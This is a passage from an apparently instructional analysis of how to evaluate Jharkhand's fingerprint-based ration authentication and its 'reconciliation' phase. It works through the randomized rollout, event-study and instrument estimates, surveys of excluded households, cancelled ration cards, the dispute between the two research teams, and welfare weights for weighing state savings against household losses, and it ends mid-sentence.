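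An intent-to-treat estimate understates the effect of using a reader, because some shops in the early group had none in use. Assignment to that group raised the share of shops using a reader by 85 percentage points, from 6% to 91%. If assignment affected households only through the readers in their shops, dividing an estimate by 0.85 gives the effect of a reader in use, so an estimate of 2.4 points becomes only slightly larger, at 2.8. If only 30% of shops had complied, the same estimate would have implied an effect of 8 points, so an evaluation should publish its compliance rate next to its results.

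### Small changes on average

From January to March 2017, the readers had almost no measurable effect on the average household. The 95% confidence interval for the change in value received ran from a loss of 25 rupees a month to a gain of 23. Muralidharan and colleagues found no meaningful change in the quality of the goods, market prices or families' food security, but collecting rations became more costly because failed trips to the shop doubled. Government spending did not fall and may have risen slightly.

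Leakage in the late blocks was 20% of the value the state sent out, and it was no lower in the early ones. This is weak evidence on whether fingerprint checks can stop theft, because the state was still sending each shop enough grain for every registered household, however much the shop had handed out the month before. When a family did not turn up, the dealer could still keep its ration. Deliveries had not changed, so leakage could fall only if households received more.

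The readers could have helped households receive more by strengthening their bargaining position, since a customer could now refuse to sign for 20 kilograms when given 17. The averages show no sign that this happened. Refusing would also have taken courage, because the dealer controlled the family's only ration shop.

Drèze, Khera and Somanchi point out in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a critique of how Muralidharan and colleagues presented the study, that at most 3% of the ration cards were fake. The fingerprint readers therefore had few imaginary customers to expose. The critique divides the remaining theft into quantity fraud, known locally as *katauti*, which a fingerprint check cannot stop, and false entries for real customers who got nothing. The fingerprint readers could expose the false entries, but only if someone then acted on the records.

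Dealers in the early blocks reported 18% lower profits than those in the late blocks. They also expected a shop licence to command a smaller bribe in future, on average 58,400 rupees (72%) below the late-block average of 81,200. The researchers take this as a sign that dealers were anticipating *reconciliation*, the next phase of the reform, in which the state would cut a shop's delivery by the amount of grain still in the shop according to the state's digital records. The lower profits are harder to explain, because leakage had not fallen. Dealers may have understated their profits, or they may have been holding back grain they would once have sold, which the study still counts as leakage because the state has sent it and no household has received it.

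### Where the added refusals fell

The chance that a beneficiary received nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points in the early blocks. Muralidharan and colleagues extrapolate this to about 296,000 people. That figure implies a base of about 12.3 million people, whereas 2.4% of all 15.1 million beneficiaries would be about 362,000.

The more serious uncertainty is statistical. The researchers report a p-value below 0.1, which normally means between 0.05 and 0.1. A 95% interval would then run from zero or slightly below it to about 5 points, or from nobody to roughly 600,000 people. On its own, the 2.4-point estimate is suggestive evidence that the readers shut people out.

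The case becomes stronger when the households are divided by whether they could use the gate at all. Before the rollout, 23% had no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card. Among these unseeded households, the chance of receiving no rice or wheat rose by 10 points, from about 20% to about 30%. The overall effect is the average of the two groups' effects, weighted by their size, so the effect on seeded households follows by subtraction:

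| Household before the rollout | Share of households | Rise in chance of receiving nothing | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseeded | 23% | 10 points | 2.3 points |
| Seeded | 77% | About 0.1 point (implied) | 0.1 point |
| All | 100% | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |

The match is approximate because the unseeded figure is for rice and wheat, while the overall figure is for all goods. Even so, less than a quarter of households bore about 96% of the added burden. Anyone who knew how the machine worked would have expected these households to suffer, so the result is less likely to be a chance finding from searching through subgroups.

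The harm was not certain beforehand, though. The researchers note that an earlier survey of ration users had found far more exclusion for reasons unrelated to Aadhaar than for reasons related to it, and that India's Supreme Court had required states to provide ways around the check.

The same arithmetic explains why the average value received hardly changed. Unseeded households lost an average of 49 rupees' worth of rice and wheat a month, about a tenth of what they would otherwise have received. Averaged over all households, the loss is about 11 rupees (0.23 × 49), well inside the interval of −25 to +23.

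An evaluator can work out beforehand how large a concentrated loss must be for a test of the average to detect it. The interval extends about 24 rupees either side of its midpoint, so a smaller average loss would not be statistically significant. If only the unseeded 23% were losing anything, they would have to lose an average of 24 ÷ 0.23, or about 104 rupees each, to reach that threshold, which is more than twice their actual loss. For an 80% chance of detection, they would have to lose about 150 rupees each, close to a third of their grain. A ministry could therefore run a large and honest experiment, find no significant change in the average, and wrongly announce that the gate had done no harm.

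The average loss of 49 rupees is consistent with about 10 in every 100 unseeded households losing their whole ration, rather than all of them getting slightly less. Since 49 rupees was 10.6% of what these households would have received without the readers, they would have averaged about 460 rupees' worth of grain. About 20% would have received nothing anyway, so the other 80% would have averaged about 580 rupees. If 10 more households in every 100 lost a ration worth 580 rupees, the average would fall by 58 rupees, slightly more than the measured loss. The remaining 70 would have received about as much as before.

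This comparison also helps with a problem in the monthly measure. Under the state's rules, a family that missed one month's ration could claim it the next month, so a month with no grain was not necessarily a permanent loss. But if most families had caught up this way, the average value received would have fallen by much less than 58 rupees. A family also could not catch up at a working reader until it had linked a number to its card.

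### Families still unlinked in October

The state launched the readers once more than 75% of ration cards had a linked Aadhaar number, and it pushed to link the rest as the machines arrived. Official records show how the share of cards without a link changed:

| | Early blocks | Late blocks |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 23.5% | 20.1% |
| October 2016 | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| May 2018 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Muralidharan and colleagues also looked separately at households whose ration cards were still unlinked in October 2016. These households were about 41 percentage points more likely to receive nothing in the early blocks than in the late ones. Multiplying 41 points by the 5.5% of cards still unlinked in the early blocks gives 2.3 points, again nearly the whole effect. This suggests that most families who linked a number in time could still collect rations, and that the harm fell mainly on about one household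 in 18.

The researchers caution that they measured this status after the rollout had begun. The table shows that between May and October, the early blocks cleared 77% of their backlog of unlinked cards, while the late blocks cleared 63%. The readers' arrival probably prompted some families to link a number. If so, the families still unlinked in the early blocks had, on average, more difficulty linking than those in the late blocks, some of whom could have linked easily but had no reason to hurry. Part of the 41-point gap may therefore reflect differences between the families. The 10-point estimate avoids this problem because it groups households by their status before any reader arrived. Evaluators should define subgroups by characteristics that the gate cannot have changed.

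A household with no linked number should have failed every time at a working reader, but the increase was well below 100 points because some of these families were already receiving nothing and others used shops that had not started using their readers. Dealers could also hand over grain without a valid scan, since the state would replace it the next month anyway. Drèze and colleagues illustrate this with a widow whose fingerprints never match. Before reconciliation, the loose accounting that made theft possible also lets the dealer give her rice, because someone else is paying for it.

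### Who had no link, and what made no difference

Unseeded households tended to be poorer and less educated than the rest, and were more likely to belong to the *scheduled tribes*, indigenous communities that India's constitution specially protects. To link a card, at least one family member had to obtain an Aadhaar number and then register it at a temporary camp, block office or district office. The dealer, whom the family saw every month, had no part in the process. People who were far from an office or uneasy with forms were likely to link their cards late.

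The experiment randomized which blocks got readers first, so the 10-point increase is a causal effect of the rollout on households whose cards were unlinked beforehand. It did not randomize the linking, so it cannot strictly prove that the missing link, rather than poverty or remoteness, shut them out. But the machine could not accept an unlinked card, and the state offered no override. These families needed more time, help with the registration, or a dealer permitted to serve them anyway.

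Muralidharan and colleagues found no evidence that the readers had worse effects in places with poor mobile connections, where many people had expected them to do most harm, or in shops whose machines had to work online. Interviewers had measured the signal strength of the four main phone networks with their own equipment.

This is reassuring about the rollout as a whole, but it does not prove that a live check works well without a signal. The state had given offline machines to shops with poor connections, which removed the live check where it was most likely to fail. The researchers randomized which blocks got readers, but the state chose the type of machine. A fair test of connectivity would have randomly assigned online and offline machines among shops with similar signals.

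The implied effect on seeded households is 0.1 points, but the overall estimate is so uncertain that the true effect on this group could easily be a point or two. One would expect worn fingerprints to cause a problem of about that size, since authentication failed for 2.5% of cards in Andhra Pradesh's logs and some of those households may have received grain by another route. The experiment was large enough to detect the harm from missing links, but not to distinguish a harmless scanner from one that excludes 1% of families.

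Smaller groups are even harder to study this way. If one household in 50 were an old person living alone, the panel would contain about 77 of them, split between early and late blocks. Drèze and colleagues surveyed 890 randomly chosen households in 32 Jharkhand villages in June 2017 and concluded that the check was a major source of exclusion and inconvenience for widows, the elderly and manual workers. Their survey had no comparison villages without readers, so it could not measure how much exclusion the readers had added. But the experiment does not contradict their conclusion, because it could have missed serious harm to groups that small.

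### How far the result carries

The two teams disagree about much of the study but not about its randomized phase. Drèze and colleagues say it confirms their verdict of "pain without gain", and Muralidharan and colleagues reply that they do not dispute this. Their agreement matters because they worked independently and used different methods, but it does not make the 2.4-point estimate more precise. The share of households receiving nothing was also not one of the three primary outcomes in the registry entry, which is another reason to put more weight on the pattern among unseeded households than on the overall figure.

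Drèze and colleagues raise one objection to the experiment itself, which is that the study gives no leakage figures from the survey taken before the rollout, so readers cannot check whether leakage was similar in the early and late blocks at the start. A large gap is possible but unlikely, because the 132 blocks were assigned at random. According to official records, the share of cards that were unlinked was initially 3.4 points higher in the early blocks. In the late blocks, households with unlinked cards were about 6 or 7 points more likely to receive nothing than those with linked cards, so this imbalance could account for only about 0.2 of the 2.4 points.

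The timing of the survey is a bigger limitation. The share of early-block shops using readers stayed at 90% to 91% from January to March 2017, and the researchers take this as a sign that the system had settled. But the linking of cards was still under way. If missing links caused nearly all the harm, the harm should have faded as the share of unlinked cards fell to almost nothing by May 2018.

That decline may be partly an illusion, however. According to Drèze and colleagues, the state's chief secretary announced in late March 2017 that every unlinked card would become void on 5 April. They also cite a finding by Muralidharan and colleagues that the state cancelled 6% of ration cards in the study districts between October 2016 and May 2018. The state called the cancelled cards fake, but survey data indicate that most belonged to real households. Cancelling an unlinked card raises the percentage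 of linked cards, as linking it would. A family that loses its card this way drops out of the denominator, and an evaluator who drew a new sample from the 2018 list would miss it.

Jharkhand was also a hard place to attempt such a reform, since it ranked 17th of 19 major states on an index of government performance. The same three economists had earlier run a large experiment in Andhra Pradesh, where the state's biometric smartcards for pensions and public-works wages reduced leakage and left beneficiaries better off. Andhra Pradesh had phased in its cards over several years and let officials pay people by hand when authentication failed, whereas Jharkhand installed its readers in less than six months with no override. The programmes differed in other ways too, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of the override, but it does show that checking fingerprints need not cause the harm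 seen in Jharkhand.

Between 1.5 and 2 million people lost benefits at some point during the reforms, but the randomized phase accounts for only about 0.3 million of them and for none of the fall in corruption. The other losses and the fall in corruption came from reconciliation, which began in every block in July 2017, leaving no blocks without it for comparison. Drèze and colleagues complained that popular summaries of the study had blurred the distinction between the two phases, and Muralidharan and colleagues conceded that they should have drawn it.

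## Estimating exclusion when the gate was not randomized

Reconciliation, the second phase of Jharkhand's reform, began in July 2017. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi illustrate it with a cardholder called Savitri, who is entitled to 20 kilograms of rice. If she gets nothing in June, the records should show no sale to her. The state will then send her dealer 20 kilograms less in July, so the dealer can no longer sell her ration and have the state replace it.

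Every block started in the same month, so researchers in Jharkhand could not observe what July would have looked like without the reform. In place of that comparison, they used the months before the change, interviews in villages, and a list of people the state had struck off.

### A sudden drop in July

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar used an *event study*, which compares what happened after a change with what the earlier trend predicted. The researcher fits a line to the months before the change, extends it, and treats the gap between the line and the actual figure as the effect:

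Effect in a month = actual value − (starting level + monthly trend × months elapsed)

Suppose deliveries were worth 600 rupees per household in January and fell by 10 rupees a month, reaching 550 in June. The trend predicts 540 for July. If the actual figure is 450, the estimated effect is a fall of 90 rupees. Comparing July with the January-to-June average of 575 would give a fall of 125, because that figure includes a decline that was already under way before the reform.

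Muralidharan and colleagues estimated the drop separately for the blocks that had received fingerprint readers early and those that had received them late. In the first month of reconciliation, the changes were:

| Change in July 2017, rupees per household | Early blocks | Late blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Value the state delivered | −182 | −92 |
| Value households received | −62 | −20 |
| Leakage (deliveries minus receipts) | −120 | −72 |
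| Share of the cut that reached households | 34% | 22% |

Between 1.2 and 1.7 million more people than expected received nothing. That is four to six times the estimate of 296,000 for the readers alone, and about 10% to 14% of beneficiaries if the base is the same.

The average loss was 62 rupees, but most of the loss probably fell on families who went home with nothing, while the rest received about as much as usual. The previous section put a typical full ration at roughly 580 rupees, so if 11 households in every 100 lost all of it, the average would fall by about 62.

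To check that reconciliation caused the drop, the researchers used sugar, salt and kerosene as a *placebo*, an outcome that the reform should not affect. The same dealers sold these goods to the same families, but the state did not reconcile them. A dealers' strike, a flooded road or a badly worded questionnaire would have affected these goods too, and they showed no such fall. The placebo also helps address the possibility that cancelled ration cards caused the drop. The state had been cancelling cards that year, and a family that lost its card would presumably have lost its sugar and kerosene along with its grain.

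Deliveries fell twice as much in the early blocks. Reconciliation explains this difference, because the early blocks had been keeping digital records for longer and had more unsold grain on the books. A statewide shortage at the government's depots would not explain it, though it could also have reduced grain deliveries without affecting the placebo goods. The lottery decided which blocks were early, so the comparison between early and late blocks relies on random assignment even though the timing of reconciliation was not randomized.

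The estimate is most reliable for July. Each later month requires extending the old trend further, and the policy was changing as the state granted exemptions. Most of the effects had faded within three months, and the government withdrew reconciliation after four months.

### Charging dealers for old stock

According to the records, the average dealer in the early blocks held more than 7,700 kilograms of undistributed grain by the end of June. Drèze and colleagues calculate that a typical shop needs about 7,500 kilograms a month, assuming 300 cards, five people per card and five kilograms per person. The recorded stock would therefore have fed a dealer's customers for a month without any delivery. But many dealers had already sold some or all of the surplus, and some of it may have spoiled. The state deducted it anyway, cutting deliveries in the early blocks by about 38% on average over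 the reconciliation period. Some dealers told cardholders that they had received no grain and so had none to give.

The retrospective bill may therefore have caused the harm, and reconciliation might have been harmless if the state had started every dealer at zero. No dealer got this *clean slate*, as Muralidharan and colleagues call it, so they had to estimate its effect from dealers with different opening balances.

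Comparing dealers with large and small balances would be misleading. A dealer might have a large balance because he steals a lot, or because many of his customers are elderly and fail the fingerprint check, and either could affect what his customers receive in July. The lottery offers a way around this problem because it gave the early blocks up to 11 months of recorded stock and the late blocks about two, for reasons unrelated to the dealers. Economists call such a source of variation an *instrument*, which means it shifts the cause of interest more or less at random and affects the outcome only through that cause.

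A rough version of the calculation needs only the July averages. The extra stock in the early blocks went with 42 rupees less in receipts (62 − 20) and 48 rupees more of a fall in leakage (120 − 72). If the effect is proportional to the stock, one can draw a line through the two groups and extend it back to a stock of zero. Where it lands depends on how much stock the late blocks had:

| Late-block stock as a share of early-block stock | Implied change in receipts with a clean slate | Implied change in leakage with a clean slate |
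|---|---|---|
| One fifth | −10 rupees | −60 rupees |
| One third | +1 rupee | −48 rupees |
| One half | +22 rupees | −24 rupees |

Muralidharan and colleagues used the full data rather than these averages, and their result resembles the lower rows. They estimate that a clean slate would have reduced leakage significantly, though by less than the actual reform did, without significantly harming households. Their best estimate of the effect on what households received was slightly positive.

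Drèze and colleagues call the instrument doubtful and the extrapolation speculative. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that they assigned the instrument by lottery, which makes it a textbook case, and that nobody has proposed another way it could have affected the results. The lottery ensured that the two groups of blocks were similar at the outset, apart from chance, but by July 2017 they may have differed in more than their recorded stock. Early blocks had also had nine more months to link cards, learn which finger to scan and find ways to cheat the machine. If that experience lessened or worsened the effects of reconciliation, the estimate would wrongly include the difference in the effect of the stock. A large bias is less likely because the readers had changed little on average before July, but experience with the machine might start to matter only when the state begins to act on its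 records.

Neither group had a stock of zero, so estimating the effect of a clean slate also requires assuming a straight line. Halving a dealer's delivery may do more than twice the harm of cutting it by a quarter, since a dealer can cover a small shortfall from grain he still has. If so, a line through the two groups would overstate the benefit of a clean slate.

Muralidharan and colleagues describe two opposing effects of reconciliation on bargaining at the counter. A dealer can now tell a customer to sign for grain she has not received, because the shop will get less next month without her fingerprint. But the dealer also needs that fingerprint, which is a reason not to send her away with nothing. The clean-slate estimate combines both effects over the first four months.

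Neither effect helps a customer whose fingerprints never match. Even if her dealer starts at zero, her first failed scan leaves her ration on his books as unsold, and the state will deduct it from the next delivery. If one household in 50 lost a 580-rupee ration this way, the average loss would be about 12 rupees. Even the randomized comparison could not have detected a loss that small, because its margin of error was about 24 rupees either way. An estimate of no average harm is therefore weak evidence that the check did not harm the people it was most likely to refuse.

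### Asking households what happened

Researchers cannot tell from deliveries and receipts why a particular family got nothing, so they have to ask. Drèze, Nazar Khalid and their co-authors did so in their June 2017 survey of 890 households in eight districts, a month before reconciliation began. They selected the households at random, which protects against a common fault of field reports. People with a grievance are easier to find, so a reporter who meets ten excluded widows cannot tell whether they are ten among 20 or ten among 2,000.

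They reported that the check excluded widows, the elderly and manual workers, and that it had little effect on leakage, partly because false identities had not been a serious problem. Because the survey started from households rather than from the machine's log, it could include people who had stopped going to the shop.

Suppose 10% of households had received nothing. With 890 unrelated households, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. But the survey covered about 28 households per village, and neighbours' outcomes tend to be alike, as in the experiment. If the correlation within a village is only 0.1, the 890 households provide as much information as about 240 unrelated ones, and the margin grows to nearly four points. For a subgroup of 50 households, such as widows living alone, it would be at least eight points. A survey like this can detect a problem that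 affects a fifth of old people, but it could not have detected the 2.4-point effect in the randomized experiment.

The harder problem is finding a comparison group. By June the readers had reached the whole state, but some shops had offline machines. The Wire reported that these worked almost exactly like the old paper register, except that people without Aadhaar could not get rations. Villages with offline machines are therefore the obvious comparison group for villages where the dealer had to check fingerprints online.

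The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the state put offline machines where connections were poor, and those villages may also have had worse roads, poorer families or less closely supervised dealers. Second, offline shops still excluded people without Aadhaar, so the comparison misses that exclusion. Suppose 5% of households went without grain under the paper system, missing Aadhaar numbers add two points in both kinds of shop, and the live fingerprint check adds one more point online. Then 8% of households would go without grain in online villages and 7% in offline ones. The one-point difference correctly measures the effect of the live check, but the whole system added three points. This matters a great deal in Jharkhand, because the experiment there traced most of the added exclusion to missing Aadhaar links rather than failed scans.

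An alternative is to ask each family why it got nothing and count those that blame the machine. This works well when the family can see the cause, but dealers can hide it. Drèze and colleagues report that some dealers told cardholders their authentication had failed when it had not. If a cardholder repeated this in a survey, a theft would be counted as a machine error. The opposite mistake became likely once reconciliation began. A dealer whose delivery had shrunk because of other people's failed scans might truthfully tell a customer that the shop had run out. She would then report a grain shortage, even though the gate had helped cause it.

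Even so, interviews can separate problems that look identical in administrative data. The Quint, a news site that followed the research team's 2017 fieldwork, described a woman named Olasi who could not walk to an Aadhaar booth and a man named Chander who could not get an Aadhaar number because he had no other ID. Asha Devi Gozu lost her pension because of a typing error on her Aadhaar card. A database might record all three only as people without a valid link. A home visit would solve Olasi's problem, but Chander needs a change in the rules on which documents are required.

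*Aadhaar Failures* (Khera, 2019) collects many more such cases. A migrant worker missed the day when officials came to link numbers, a woman waited 13 months after handing in her paperwork, and another man was asked for 120 rupees to make the link. Local officials often could not help because they did not know what the system's error codes meant. Khera also cites a list, compiled with the activist Siraj Dutta and others, of 42 hunger-related deaths since 2017 that they attribute to compulsory Aadhaar. Case collections like these show how a gate fails and how severe the consequences can be. They cannot be used to estimate a rate, because nobody knows how many people had the same problem and were never found, or how many would have gone hungry under the old system too.

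### Following up the deleted names

In September 2017 the Jharkhand government listed the mass cancellation of "fake" ration cards among its achievements. Six days later, Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl whose family had lost its card, died after prolonged hunger. Drèze and colleagues say that officials cancelled cards without telling the families or explaining why.

When a genuine household's card is cancelled, no shop records the false refusal, because the household is no longer on the list. To measure such refusals, researchers have to start from the deleted names and look for the people. Muralidharan and colleagues counted 144,161 deleted cards in the districts they studied. The Wire reported their estimate that close to 88% had belonged to genuine households. That is about 127,000 households, or some 580,000 people at the average household size in the study area.

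One can judge the deletions as a gate by combining this estimate with two earlier figures from the same study, the 6% of cards that the state cancelled and the 3% at most that were fake. For every 1,000 cards, that gives roughly:

| | Real household | No real household |
|---|---|---|
| **Card kept** | 917 | 23 |
| **Card deleted** | 53 | 7 |

The false refusal rate is 53 out of 970, or about 5.5%. The deletions removed only 7 of the 30 fake cards. If fewer cards were fake, the deletions removed a larger share of them (7 out of 10 if only 1% were fake), but the number of real households deleted hardly changes. A missing Aadhaar link was some evidence that a card was fake, because fake cards were more common among the deleted cards than among cards in general, but it was far too weak to justify deleting a card without a visit.

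The state's accounts show a saving for every deleted card, whether or not anyone was eating the grain. Take 100 deleted cards, each with a ration worth 500 rupees a month, and suppose that dealers had been stealing a fifth of what real households were due. These numbers are invented, apart from the 88%:

| Effect of deleting 100 cards | Rupees a month |
|---|---|
| Food that 88 real households no longer receive | 35,200 |
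| Theft from those households' rations that stops | 8,800 |
| Theft through 12 fake cards that stops | 6,000 |
| Total fall in government spending | 50,000 |

A finance ministry would report 50,000 rupees saved, but less than a third of that is prevented theft. Even the 8,800 rupees in the second row is a doubtful success, because the state stopped a dealer from taking part of a family's grain by withholding all of it. An accurate account of savings has to subtract the food that entitled people lost.

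"Genuine household" also needs a careful definition. A family may exist but earn too much to qualify, so removing it would be correct. Drèze and colleagues think such families were a small minority, since most households in rural Jharkhand are eligible and the state had not selected cards for deletion by income. Families whom interviewers cannot find are a bigger problem. If interviewers look for 100 deleted households, find 80, establish that eight never existed and cannot trace the other 12, the genuine share could be from 80% to 92%, and an evaluator should publish that range. Poor families often move for work, so counting every untraced family as fake would repeat the state's mistake.

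Outsiders could not easily run this check. The state's totals for the cancelled cards ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million at different times in 2017, and by September 2020 the state had still not released the list.

Savings in Jharkhand's pension programme were counted the same way. The Wire's *In Jharkhand’s Kunti, Mandatory Aadhaar for Pension Has Excluded the Most Vulnerable* reports that the government claimed to have deleted nearly 300,000 "fake" pensioners in 2016–17 and saved two billion rupees. That is about 6,700 rupees per name, or 560 a month for a year, as if every deleted pensioner had been fraudulent. But The Wire examined the government's reply to a freedom-of-information request and found that only 7% of the deleted pensioners in seven districts could be called fraudulent.

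Some of the other 93% had probably died, and the state should remove a dead pensioner even if nobody has committed fraud, so 93% can't be treated as the share wrongly removed. The figure also covers only the districts that answered the request. An evaluator would need to sort the names into living and eligible, living but ineligible, dead, duplicate, and untraced before calculating a false refusal rate.

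Rural families need job cards to get public work. At a meeting in July 2017, several officials admitted that it was common to cancel unlinked cards to meet a target of linking 100% of them. This helps explain why there were so many bad deletions, since deleting a card is quicker than helping a family to link it.

Khera found that officials had reinstated some pensioners, but few received the payments they had missed. At least one woman completed the paperwork after her deletion without success. A follow-up survey should therefore record how long each exclusion lasted and whether the state repaid the arrears. Otherwise, someone who was off the list for 13 months and returned without receiving arrears would look like a success.

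### The dispute over leakage

In autumn 2020, the two research teams argued on the website Ideas for India about what the Jharkhand evidence showed. They agreed that the readers alone had not reduced leakage and that reconciliation had deprived many people of food. They disagreed about whether reconciliation had also reduced corruption.

Drèze and colleagues' best argument is that July's fall in measured leakage was a temporary recovery of past leakage rather than a lasting reduction. The study's leakage figure compares deliveries and receipts within a single month. Suppose a shop normally gets 100 kilograms and hands out 80. In July, the state sends only 60, and the dealer hands out 70 by drawing on 10 kilograms left in his store. Measured leakage drops from 20 kilograms to minus 10 because the state has recovered grain that it had counted as lost in earlier months.

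Muralidharan and colleagues reply that the timing and pattern of the drop in leakage fit the policy well. Leakage had been steady for half a year, dropped in the month when reconciliation began, dropped only for reconciled goods, and returned to trend when the policy ended. They add that their critics accept the estimate of increased exclusion, which comes from the same event study. It is hard to accept that estimate and reject the leakage estimate on the grounds that reconciliation was not randomized.

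This answers doubts about the method well, but it does not answer the accounting objection. Both teams can be right, because reconciliation caused measured leakage to fall and much of the fall may have been a one-off. One could test this by adding up leakage from the months when dealers built up their stocks through the months when they ran them down. If dealers were only returning old grain, the July drop should partly cancel the earlier losses, and the rate of theft should be no lower afterwards. Four months of half-enforced policy were too few to find out. Drèze and colleagues infer from the study's tables that by the fourth month leakage was above the earlier trend, while households were still receiving less than before.

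The teams also chose different figures for the harm. Households bore 34% of the cut in deliveries in the early blocks in the first month, but 49% over all four months. Muralidharan and colleagues prefer the first month as a guide to the future, because the state was then following its own rules most closely. In later months many dealers had negative stocks on record, which is physically impossible and suggests that the state was no longer deducting everything it claimed to be owed. Drèze and colleagues rely on the four-month figure, and they criticise the other team for still using the first-month split in an Ideas for India article after correcting the paper.

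The four-month figure is the right one for counting the harm the episode did. It is less clear which figure to use for a forecast. Muralidharan and colleagues' explanation implies that strict enforcement would keep the households' share near a third. But the share may also have risen because dealers used up their spare grain in July and had nothing left to soften later cuts. In that case, strict enforcement would have pushed it higher still. An inspector could have distinguished between these explanations by weighing the sacks in a sample of shops each month. The digital records are not enough, since they show only how much grain should be in each shop.

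Drèze and colleagues also fairly pointed out that the experiment's original analysis plan did not mention reconciliation. The researchers dated their plan for studying it April 2018, well after they had finished collecting data. A plan written that late gives less protection against choosing an analysis for its results. This is probably a small problem here, because the state had fixed the starting date and the drop was large, but the clean-slate estimate involved more choices and deserves more caution.

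Dealers also adapted after reconciliation began. Drèze and colleagues saw some take fingerprints without handing over grain, and the survey data suggest that the machines recorded sales to people who had received nothing. A dealer can also meet a shortfall by taking five kilograms from Savitri's ration for a few months. These tricks make a shop's records balance while its customers get less. An evaluator who used the machine's records instead of interviews would therefore find that corruption had fallen, even if dealers had only changed how they took the grain.

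The fingerprint check's share of the credit or blame is less clear. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that it made reconciliation possible by producing digital records that customers had signed, but they agree with their critics that reconciliation does not need a live online check. Drèze and colleagues would use smart cards, which could record sales without relying on a central server. If smart cards could support the same deductions, the gain from the fingerprint check is only what it adds beyond them, which no one in Jharkhand measured.

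Muralidharan and colleagues think the choice of technology matters less than what a government wants from it. Andhra Pradesh introduced its smartcards to improve service, and it let officials override failures, while Jharkhand was trying to save money. But Khera reported that 20,000 pensioners in Andhra Pradesh could not get their pensions despite a functioning exemption system. We can't tell how often that system failed without knowing how many pensioners needed an exemption.

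Some readers told Muralidharan and colleagues that they had exaggerated the harm by measuring a difficult transition. Khera expected much of the harm to last, because local officials have little power to correct errors in such a centralised system. The 2017 data cannot show whether it would have lasted, since the government dropped the policy before it could stabilise. Jharkhand reintroduced reconciliation in August 2018, after the study had ended. Two years into this second attempt, Drèze and colleagues wrote that its consequences were still unknown. Muralidharan and colleagues recommended that call centres continually phone beneficiaries to find out whether they were getting their grain.

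## Putting a cost on false refusals and testing backup routes

A family refused by a fingerprint reader in Jharkhand might lose a month's grain, or might lose only a morning and collect the grain the next day. To compare the harm from refusals with the money the system saves, an evaluator has to put a price on both outcomes and find out how many refused families got their grain by another route.

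### What a refusal costs

| Cost | How to measure it | Example from India |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit lost | Value received, compared with similar places that have no gate | 49 rupees a month for Jharkhand households with no linked Aadhaar number |
| Repeat trips | Trips that ended without the benefit | Failed trips per household rose from 0.13 to 0.26 |
| Time and travel | Fares, plus hours priced at what the person could have earned | Cost of collecting rations rose from 41 to 48 rupees a month |
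| Fees | Payments to correct a record, official or otherwise | 700 rupees to update fingerprints at home |
| Choice of collector | Who went, and who would have gone without the check | A neighbour can no longer fetch a widow's grain |

Repeat trips use up time and fares, so an evaluator should record them separately but add them to the total only once.

The figures on trips and collection costs come from the randomized comparison of early and late blocks. Muralidharan and colleagues found that the readers raised households' cost of collecting rations by 17% and cost the state 6.2 rupees per ration card. Leakage did not fall in that phase, so neither households nor the state gained anything measurable in return.

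The averages again don't show who made the failed trips. Thirteen extra failed trips per 100 households could mean that 13 households each made one wasted walk, or that one old man made all 13.

Households that eventually get their grain may still have needed repeated attempts or another trip. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) reviews a Center for Global Development survey of 633 households in Rajasthan. Fewer than a quarter of beneficiaries passed the biometric check on their first attempt, though about 96% passed within four. Of the people who left without rations because the check failed, 70% had to return the next day, some with another family member.

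Pricing time at the wage a person could have earned works for a labourer who loses half a day's pay. But it values at zero the time of an 80-year-old widow who has no wage to lose, although the walk may be harder for her than for anyone else. Reporting hours as well as rupees includes her loss.

A family's loss of choice over who collects its grain is easy to overlook because it can happen without a failed scan. Suppose a grandfather used to fetch the grain at no cost. His fingerprints no longer match, so his daughter goes instead and loses 100 rupees in wages each month. She passes on the first press, so the shop's log shows a success and the family gets all its grain, but the check costs them 1,200 rupees a year. An interviewer can discover this by asking who went to the shop and who would have gone if anyone in the family could collect the grain.

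### How much is a poor family's rupee worth?

The reconciliation phase did save the state money, which can be weighed against the harm to households. According to the event-study estimates, in the first month the state spent 182 rupees less per household in the early blocks, and households received 62 rupees less. Whether the savings justified the loss depends on how much more a rupee matters to a family on rations than to the state.

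Call that ratio the weight. A weight of 2 means that taking one rupee from a family does as much harm as saving two rupees does good. The policy comes out ahead if the saving is larger than the weight times the loss, so there is a weight at which the two are equal:

Break-even weight = fall in state spending ÷ fall in what households receive

For the early blocks in July 2017, that is 182 ÷ 62, or about 2.9. The saving outweighs the loss only if a beneficiary's rupee counts less than about 2.9 times the state's. Other months and blocks give different answers:

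| | Fall in state spending | Fall in household receipts | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early blocks, first month | 182 rupees | 62 rupees | 2.9 |
| Late blocks, first month | 92 rupees | 20 rupees | 4.6 |
| Early blocks, four-month average | Each 100 rupees | 49 rupees | 2.0 |
| Late blocks, four-month average | Each 100 rupees | 34 rupees | 2.9 |

An official who gives a poor family's rupee a weight of 2.5 would approve the policy based on the first month's figures but reject it based on the four-month figures for the early blocks. The dispute described earlier over which months to use can therefore change the decision.

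The weight can be set with a common rule in welfare economics, which makes the value of an extra rupee inversely proportional to what a household lives on. If the saved money would otherwise go to households living on 3,000 rupees a month, a household living on 1,200 gets a weight of 2.5. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that savings also belong to the public because they free money for other programmes, and regard an emphasis on savings as a legitimate political choice. The weight then depends on where the money goes. It would be close to 1 if the state spent the savings on school meals for the same families, and much higher if the state used them to cut a tax that only the well-off pay.

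The formula also ignores the dealers' losses. Of the 182 rupees, 120 came from lower leakage. If a dealer's rupee counted as much as the state's, the net saving would be 62 rupees, the same as the household loss, and the break-even weight would be exactly 1. Most people would not count a thief's lost income as a harm, but some of the missing grain had probably spoiled, and a dealer who had to make up for spoiled grain deserves more sympathy.

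Adding the other costs lowers the break-even weight a little. If collecting rations still cost households an extra 7 rupees in July, and the state deducts 6.2 rupees for the machines from its saving, the weight is 175.8 ÷ 69, or about 2.5.

The most serious omission is that a few families bore most of the loss. As estimated earlier, the average of 62 rupees probably reflects about 11 households in every 100 losing a whole ration. Under the rule above, each further rupee a household loses hurts more than the last, because the household has less left. For a household that starts with 1,200 rupees a month, including its rations, the average weight on the lost rupees is:

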